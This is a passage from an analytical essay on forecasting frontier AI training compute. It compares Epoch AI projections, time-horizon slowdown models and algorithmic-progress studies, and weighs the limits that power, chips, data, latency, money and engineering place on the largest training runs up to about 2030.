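The weight w begins at 1 in 2022, when only the fast trend counts, and falls towards 0. The printed formula gives a weight of 0.61 at the reversion date R, although Epoch AI describes it as one-half. If R is 2030, the weight reaches one-half about a year and a half after that date, and compute grows 3.6-fold a year in 2025 and 2.4-fold a year in 2030. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 such paths, drawing a new reversion date and a new random sample of past models for each.

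The median projection for the largest training run of 2025 was 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10^25.90), and the upper end of the range was 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (10^26.14). Whether these figures were too low depends on the month in which they are checked. At the beginning of 2025, the largest published estimate was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, which is below the median. The later estimate for Grok 4 is more than six times the median and 3.6 times the upper end.

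The built-in slowdown explains little of the miss. For a reversion date of 2030, it lowers the 2025 figure by only 11% if growth accumulates year by year. Epoch AI's formula for a whole path, taken literally, applies the 2025 growth rate to every year since 2022, which lowers the figure by 28%. Either way, most of the miss must have come from starting too low or from the tendency of record-setting runs to arrive in jumps.

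By 2030, however, the same slowdown reduces compute more than fivefold. The median for that year, 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is close to the result with 18-month steps, and even the upper end of the range, 3 × 10²⁹, is below the baseline. The 2025 projection therefore barely tested the slowdown, and its failure doesn't show that growth will continue unchanged. Astra has brought the record closer to the projection. By September 2026, the median path had reached 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on whether the 2025 figure applies to the middle or the start of the year. Astra's compute is 1.5 to 3 times that.

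The clearer mistake was that the range extended much further down than up, because uncertainty about the reversion date could make growth slower than the fast trend but never faster. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should still allow for a few unusually large training runs before it starts. Epoch AI called the results projections rather than predictions because they only continued past trends.

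Epoch AI projected when training runs might reach the sizes that Ajeya Cotra suggested, in a 2020 report, could be enough for AI that transforms the world. It projected that they would reach the middle size, about 10^34.4 FLOP, in August 2046, with a range from 2039 to 2060. For milestones that far away, small differences in growth change the projected date by decades.

### What slower compute would mean for capabilities

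Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made a similar calculation for a milestone much closer to today's systems. They used the time horizon, a measure from the AI-testing nonprofit METR. A model with a time horizon of one hour at 50% reliability succeeds half the time at software tasks that take skilled people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

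The calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The other is that algorithms improve only through experiments, so that the rate of improvement depends on how much compute researchers have for them. New ideas may become harder to find as algorithms improve. After a short adjustment period, the model gives

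growth of time horizon = e × (1 + q) × growth of compute

All growth rates here are logarithmic. The number e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The number q is the percentage by which algorithms improve when experimental compute rises by 1%. The formula assumes that developers keep the same split of compute between training and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for q from earlier work.

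If e and q stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. The forecast doesn't need separate values for e and q, since it uses the past ratio between the growth rates of compute and the time horizon. To estimate past compute, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending forecast up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the rate for the forecast's final year. They also assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

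AI then reaches a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for the stricter milestone because it comes later on either path, so more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slow years. The delay also grows for later milestones in the scenario with 18-month steps.

Even 80% reliability may be too low for many uses. METR (2026) warns that people can't hand a model every task shorter than its 50% time horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. By the forecast's logic, a slowdown would delay such high reliability even longer.

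The seven-year estimate is less certain than the formula suggests. To check that e is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They had 30 data points, and for Qwen they inferred the time horizons from other benchmarks. A straight line on logarithmic axes fitted well, but the largest models gained somewhat less than it predicted. When they allowed for such diminishing returns, the projected delays grew. The delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

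They also tested what happens if human researchers contribute to better algorithms, which makes little difference to their result. If the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The assumption about proportions matters more for engineering obstacles, because hardware failures and communication delays mainly affect the largest runs, while researchers can do many experiments on smaller clusters. If 18-month steps slow all of a company's compute, the time horizon grows a third more slowly, and its doubling time rises from 7 to 10.5 months. If they slow only the training runs and experimental compute grows as before, the formula gives 17% slower growth, or a doubling time of about 8.4 months.

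A shortage of new data centres would affect both the largest training runs and research experiments. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to leave researchers with fewer or smaller experiments, which would make new algorithms harder to find. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues therefore applies better to a general slowdown in data-centre construction than to a problem that affects only the largest runs.

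### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The assumption that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress rules out the possibility that AI systems doing the work of researchers could speed up progress even while compute stood still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong this feedback would have to be to sustain an acceleration by itself. It measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and finds that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

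They then estimated the actual effect. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points in the index since early 2025. That gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answers overstate the gain, but they also think the effect is growing. Their result supports the forecast for now without justifying its assumption for the 2030s, when most of the seven-year delay would accumulate.

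Progress also depends on compute when feedback is below the threshold. More training compute produces more capable models, which help researchers improve algorithms. A slowdown in compute would also reduce this help.

Another objection is that progress may have sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and uses a fitted formula to convert positions on it into time horizons. Its trend for the best models implies that time horizons double about every four months, not seven. If time horizons now grow this much faster and compute does not, the ratio between the two isn't fixed, and a forecast based on the old ratio overstates the delay. However, the conversion is approximate, and a faster trend doesn't by itself show that progress could continue with less compute.

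Evidence on past algorithms instead suggests a closer link with compute. Ho and others had estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing improvements from small models one at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. When they included other studies' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was still less than a hundredfold.

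Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by comparing models of increasing size. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM (long short-term memory), and its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When the researchers extrapolated this trend to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, even the version of the transformer developers first used had a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, added a factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the gain the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

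If that is right, a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress appeared only because developers kept increasing compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up. A ceiling on the size of runs would then also be a ceiling on capability, however much research continued.

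The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for the comparison had 29 million parameters, far smaller than today's models, and the 352-fold figure depends on extending the fitted lines by several orders of magnitude. They also tested no innovations from after 2023, so they left out recent advances in reinforcement learning. The historical pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for, since they expected more compute every year and had good reason to choose methods that would benefit from it. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work better at a fixed size.

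A ceiling on the largest runs wouldn't necessarily stop researchers from finding improvements that depend on compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates these from improvements that help equally at every scale, and points out that researchers may often discover the compute-dependent ones in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues are less optimistic, because a method whose advantage appears only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. Developers would then have to use a lot of compute to find out whether it works.

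If an obstacle affects only the largest runs, the size of the slowdown depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If algorithms improve equally well at any scale, 18-month steps reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 17%. If most improvements need larger runs to take effect, the reduction is closer to a third, even when researchers have all the experimental compute they want.

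## How do engineering limits compare with limits of money, data, chips and power?

Judging by what AI companies and their suppliers report, the shortage of chips is the tightest limit on AI computing in 2026. Power, data and money could each hold back the largest training runs around the end of the decade. Engineering problems are less likely to stop growth outright, but they reduce the training that developers get from each chip, megawatt and dollar, so developers reach the other limits sooner.

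### Epoch AI's study of growth to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth at that rate would raise this to 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030. Epoch AI considered four possible limits: power, chip production, data and latency. For each, it estimated the largest run possible in 2030, with an 80% interval.

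The paper concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected developers to run short of power first and chips second. It considered data the most uncertain of the four limits and expected latency to matter only for much larger runs. Training compute has since grown as projected. Starting from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two years of fourfold annual growth gives 8 × 10²⁶, and GPT-6 Astra used about 10²⁷.

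Epoch AI asked what is technically possible, so it didn't try to predict whether anyone would pay for such runs. It also made no separate allowance for hardware failures or the time needed to get a new cluster working. It acknowledges in an appendix that utilisation gets worse as clusters grow, but leaves this out of its estimates.

### Power

Epoch AI started from Llama 3, whose cluster of 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. By 2030, however, chips would do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long:

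27 MW × 5,000/(4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

or roughly 6 gigawatts. From contracts and reported plans, Epoch AI judged that one campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Several sites together could use more. If the capacity of all US data centres grew 15% a year, it would reach about 90 gigawatts, of which other uses would take 60. The largest company might hold a third of the remaining 30 and use 80% of its share for one run, which gives 8 gigawatts. With the uncertainties included, the range is 2 to 45 gigawatts, or 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

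Power came first in the ranking because even a 5-gigawatt campus would be barely large enough and electricity grids expand slowly. A transmission line takes about ten years to complete, and new power plants were waiting around five years for a grid connection. But Epoch AI thought a determined company could ease the power constraint. Gas plants take under two years to build, and by its estimate the power supply would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030.

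Since then, the largest sites have grown faster than this cautious range suggested. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts xAI's Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which means its chips together are as fast as 1.5 million H100s. In nine months, at 40% utilisation and 90% effective training time, they could perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is already above the bottom of the range for 2030. The site also uses only about 630 watts per H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI had assumed 1,700 watts for an H100 with its cooling and other equipment.

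A single campus could still become too small for the largest training run. If the largest run keeps growing fourfold a year from Grok 4 (the baseline of the earlier scenarios), it will use 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2030. A nine-month run of that size needs about 59 million H100-equivalents, or 37 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve the power needed, and four more years of efficiency gains at the rate Epoch AI assumed would reduce it further, to 7 gigawatts. That is more than any campus in the 2024 estimate, but several sites together could easily supply it.

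### Chips

Epoch AI's central estimate was that a developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with a range of 20 to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. It expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year, limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit, and by the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips. Because few companies can do either, Epoch AI thought a shortage of chips would be harder to relieve than a shortage of power.

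*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a US policy institute, reports that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production has since become a tighter one. TSMC and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they had overbuilt after the pandemic. They can't make up for this quickly, because a new factory takes two to four years. TSMC's lines for the most advanced AI chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run near or above 100%, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance.

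Memory is scarce too. High-bandwidth memory needs three to four times as many wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves fewer wafers for everything else. Some memory prices rose by over 600% in 2025. TSMC's chief executive expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Epoch AI had foreseen the pressure on memory, but it hadn't expected wafers for processors to be the main problem, since Nvidia's H100s used only about 5% of the relevant TSMC capacity at the time of its forecast.

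Even so, the supply of AI chips is growing quickly. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that rising production and faster chips would together give growth of 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, so the actual rate is in the upper half of that range. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

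According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had just over 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in January 2026. If one training run could use 26% of the world's stock, as Epoch AI assumed, the stock would have to reach about 385 million by 2030 for that run to get 100 million. That would require the stock to grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.3 each year, which is slower than sales are growing now.

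The 26% share may be too high for an independent developer. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the world's stock. If OpenAI kept that share and used 80% of its capacity for one run, the central estimate would fall from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, below the baseline for mid-2030.

For now, a developer can enlarge its biggest training run by using more of the chips it already has. Astra's 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips equal about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's estimated capacity. If that capacity grows 2.5-fold each year and the computing power used in the largest run grows fourfold, the run would take up 80% of capacity after about three and a half years. If the run grew fivefold each year, it would reach that share in about two and a half years. Longer runs would postpone this somewhat.

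### Data

A training run on D tokens takes 0.3 × D² FLOP if it uses 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text without duplicates, over 30 times as many as the largest known training datasets of 2024. Training on all of it once would allow a run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The baseline run for mid-2030 would need 1,300 trillion tokens, more than twice as many.

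Images and video could supply more data. Epoch AI counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet and guessed that each image or second is worth 22 tokens of text, or some 400 trillion tokens in total. The total depends heavily on that guess. Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens possible, and one published model uses 1,024 for a single image. Developers also discard much of the web as low quality and can train on the rest several times. Allowing for these uncertainties, Epoch AI estimated that there are 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion usable tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. It is unclear how much visual data helps a model to reason, so even with a large total, developers might lack the data they most need.

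Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, could greatly ease the limit on data. In Epoch AI's calculation, a model that works through a problem step by step uses ten times as much compute to answer, but its answers are as good as those of a model trained with ten times as much compute. Its output could therefore help train a model of that larger size. Generating the data would take about as much compute as the training itself.

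If developers can use compute to produce training data, a shortage of data would act like any other loss of efficiency. With compute growing fourfold a year, using half of it to produce data would put developers six months behind where they would otherwise be. Epoch AI calls this very speculative. Producing data this way works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Models that learn too much from their own output may also get worse.

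There is less new evidence about data than about chips or power. Epoch AI (2025) still expected growth to continue until 2030 but said it may require synthetic and non-text data. The shift to reinforcement learning is already moving training toward such data.

### Latency

Epoch AI's range for the latency limit was 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, which includes the latency wall of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found. But Epoch AI allowed runs of up to nine months instead of three and batches of at least 60 million tokens instead of 4 million, and both changes raise the limit.

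Epoch AI also assumed longer delays for very large clusters. Among the eight GPUs of one server, a matrix multiplication and the exchange of data that follows take about 14 microseconds. In a cluster of 300 million H100s, each exchange would have to involve about 16 servers, which raises the time to 50 microseconds. With batches of 60 million tokens, the longer delay reduces the largest possible training run from 6 × 10³¹ to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI ranked latency as the least restrictive limit because even the lower figure is 14 times the baseline for mid-2030.

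### Money

In a CNAS report, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) projected training compute with and without limits on cost and hardware. He started from GPT-4, with a cost of $50 million for the final training run. In the version with limits, costs initially double every 9.7 months, and the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year, an increase he describes as arbitrary. Chips in this version also improve more slowly from 2027 and stop improving by 2035, as transistors approach the size of a silicon atom.

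| | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute if trends continue (FLOP) | 8.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 3.5 × 10³² |
| Cost of the final run | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion | $8 trillion |
| Compute with both limits (FLOP) | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 8.1 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Cost of the final run | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |

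The two limits make the 2030 training run about 15 times smaller, a larger effect than most engineering obstacles have in the earlier scenarios. The version with limits implies roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026, about what Astra used, but the match can't be because companies reached the limits Scharre had in mind. He assumed that a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, or about $140 billion each on average, most of it for AI. Chip performance per dollar has also risen faster than he assumed, by 1.49-fold a year since 2023 instead of 1.39-fold.

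Some of the spending doesn't add computing power right away because it pays for leases and power contracts for later years, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The developers' own spending is smaller but growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also reports that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

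Training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. If training compute grows fourfold a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, the cost of the largest run will grow 2.7-fold a year and reach $70 billion in mid-2030. On Epoch AI's faster trend, in which compute grows fivefold a year and costs grow 3.5-fold, the largest run would cost about $260 billion by then. A developer with $100 billion to spend on one run could keep up with the slower trend until late 2030 and the faster one until autumn 2029.

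Whether investors will pay such sums depends on revenue. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the capital spending of the five large cloud companies was about to exceed their operating cash flow, so further growth would depend more on borrowing and outside investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the leading developers plan projects that cost far more than their current profits. If investors lost confidence, however, financing could become an obstacle much faster than a shortage of power or chips could develop.

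### The limits side by side

The table compares these estimates with the engineering obstacles. The dates show when the baseline reaches each size of run. The power and chip figures are for supply in 2030, so a shortage could begin earlier, when supply is smaller, or later if supply keeps growing after 2030.

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) | Baseline reaches it | Main effect | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
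| Power on one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Autumn 2027 to early 2030 | Ceiling for the site | Using several sites |
| Power at several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Early 2028 to mid-2031 | Delay | New power plants and lines |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Spring 2029 to early 2032 | Delay | New factories; a larger share for one run |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | End of 2028 to late 2034 | Loss | Images, video, synthetic data |
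| Money | About 8 × 10²⁹ for $100 billion | Late 2030 | Delay | Revenue; cheaper chips |
| Hardware failures | No fixed size; about 300,000 chips with ordinary restarts | Possibly with the next clusters | Loss, then ceiling | Restarting only the affected part |
| Communication between chips | 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ before efficiency falls | Early 2028 to late 2031 | Loss | Larger batches; faster links |
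| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Late 2031 to spring 2034 | Ceiling | Longer runs; larger batches; new network designs |
| Starting up a new cluster | No fixed size | With every new generation | Delay | Trial runs; building in phases |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the limits is uncertain. Failures and slow start-up cause problems earliest, but developers can keep increasing training compute while they deal with them. Latency is the only engineering obstacle in the table that would stop growth in FLOP, and growth would probably reach the limits of power, chips and money first.

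### How the limits affect one another

Lost efficiency makes useful compute more expensive. If effective training time falls from 96% to 44%, as Meta calculated for ordinary restarts on 100,000 chips, a developer needs 96/44 ≈ 2.2 times as many chip-hours for the same useful compute, and each useful operation costs 2.2 times as much. The same drop would reduce Epoch AI's central estimate of the largest run that chip supply allows in 2030 from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The same number of chips would then be too few to reach the baseline.

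When one site can't get enough power, developers have to connect sites over a wider area. Epoch AI calculated that distance alone would hardly limit training. Sites on an 11,000 km ring around the United States could still exchange gradients 240 million times in 300 days, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP with batches of 60 million tokens. The capacity of the links is a tighter limit. Epoch AI expected connections of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits a second by 2030, which would allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. A connection of 4,000 terabits a second would be ten times as fast as the network Microsoft announced in 2025, but still too slow for the baseline run of mid-2030 unless developers used larger batches.

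Scarce data can ease the latency limit. A model of a given size that trains on half as many tokens needs half as many steps, so each step can take longer. But it also uses half as much compute and learns less. Keeping the compute the same would require a larger model. With only 500 trillion tokens, a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train a model of about 170 trillion parameters, instead of the 65 trillion that would be best if there were enough data.

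With a fixed batch size, that run would need fewer steps by a factor of 2.6. Each step would take longer because larger models usually have more layers, but the minimum training time would still fall by half. But the critical batch size also shrinks when there is less data, which reduces the saving to about a quarter. Training on the same text several times doesn't save any steps.

Longer runs ease the power limit as well as the latency limit. A 5-gigawatt campus could complete about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, according to Epoch AI, and 2 × 10²⁹ in 300 days. But a 300-day run is a little longer than the economic limit of about nine months.

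Expecting one shortage can also cause another. CNAS points out that a company that expects to be short of power will order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Delays in getting clusters to work could have the same effect, since a developer with 100,000 idle chips is unlikely to order the next 200,000 on time.

However, small groups of chips at scattered sites can generate synthetic data or answer users' questions. Moving this work out of their largest clusters would let developers use the power and chips there for training, but they may not have many chips to spare. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold.

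### Is engineering a secondary limit?

Engineering limits are arguably secondary because money and skill can solve most of them fairly quickly. Raising effective training time from 44% to 80% gives a cluster 1.8 times as much useful compute. For a cluster that cost $5.3 billion, like the first Colossus, that gain is worth as much as another $4.3 billion of equipment, a sum that would pay for a great many engineers. A company can also order more optical fibre, keep spare servers ready or rewrite its software within months, while a chip factory takes years to build.

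Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly names investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. It does not include the difficulty of making chips work together among them.

Scharre suggests the opposite in an appendix. Engineering may limit the growth of the largest runs more than cost does, he argues, because raising the money for 100,000 chips could be easier than connecting them into a usable cluster. Several companies have since connected that many, so his example now looks too pessimistic. But his point about skilled people still applies, as OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5 showed. Even with more money, OpenAI could not have found some of that run's faults before the cluster existed.

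Engineering problems also add to the delays caused by every other limit. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. If developers need another six months to get a run working well, and the next expansion waits for the result, each step takes 30 months instead of 24. Growth that would have been fourfold a year falls to threefold. Developers could avoid most of this slowdown by overlapping projects. The delay is most harmful when chips and power are scarce, because developers then can't rent another cluster to make up for a late one.

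The evidence for a chip shortage doesn't settle which view is right. Much of it comes from executives, who have good reason to tell investors that demand exceeds supply and little reason to mention clusters that work badly. Prices are better evidence. CNAS cites data showing that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more in 2026 than it did several years earlier, which would be strange if companies had large numbers of chips they couldn't use.

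But a high rental price only shows that computing power as a whole is scarce. Most of the demand may come from serving users and running experiments, which don't require 100,000 chips to work as one machine. OpenAI used only about 15% of its estimated capacity for Astra. It may have needed the rest for its customers, doubted that a larger run would be worth the money, or not yet been able to keep a much larger cluster running efficiently.
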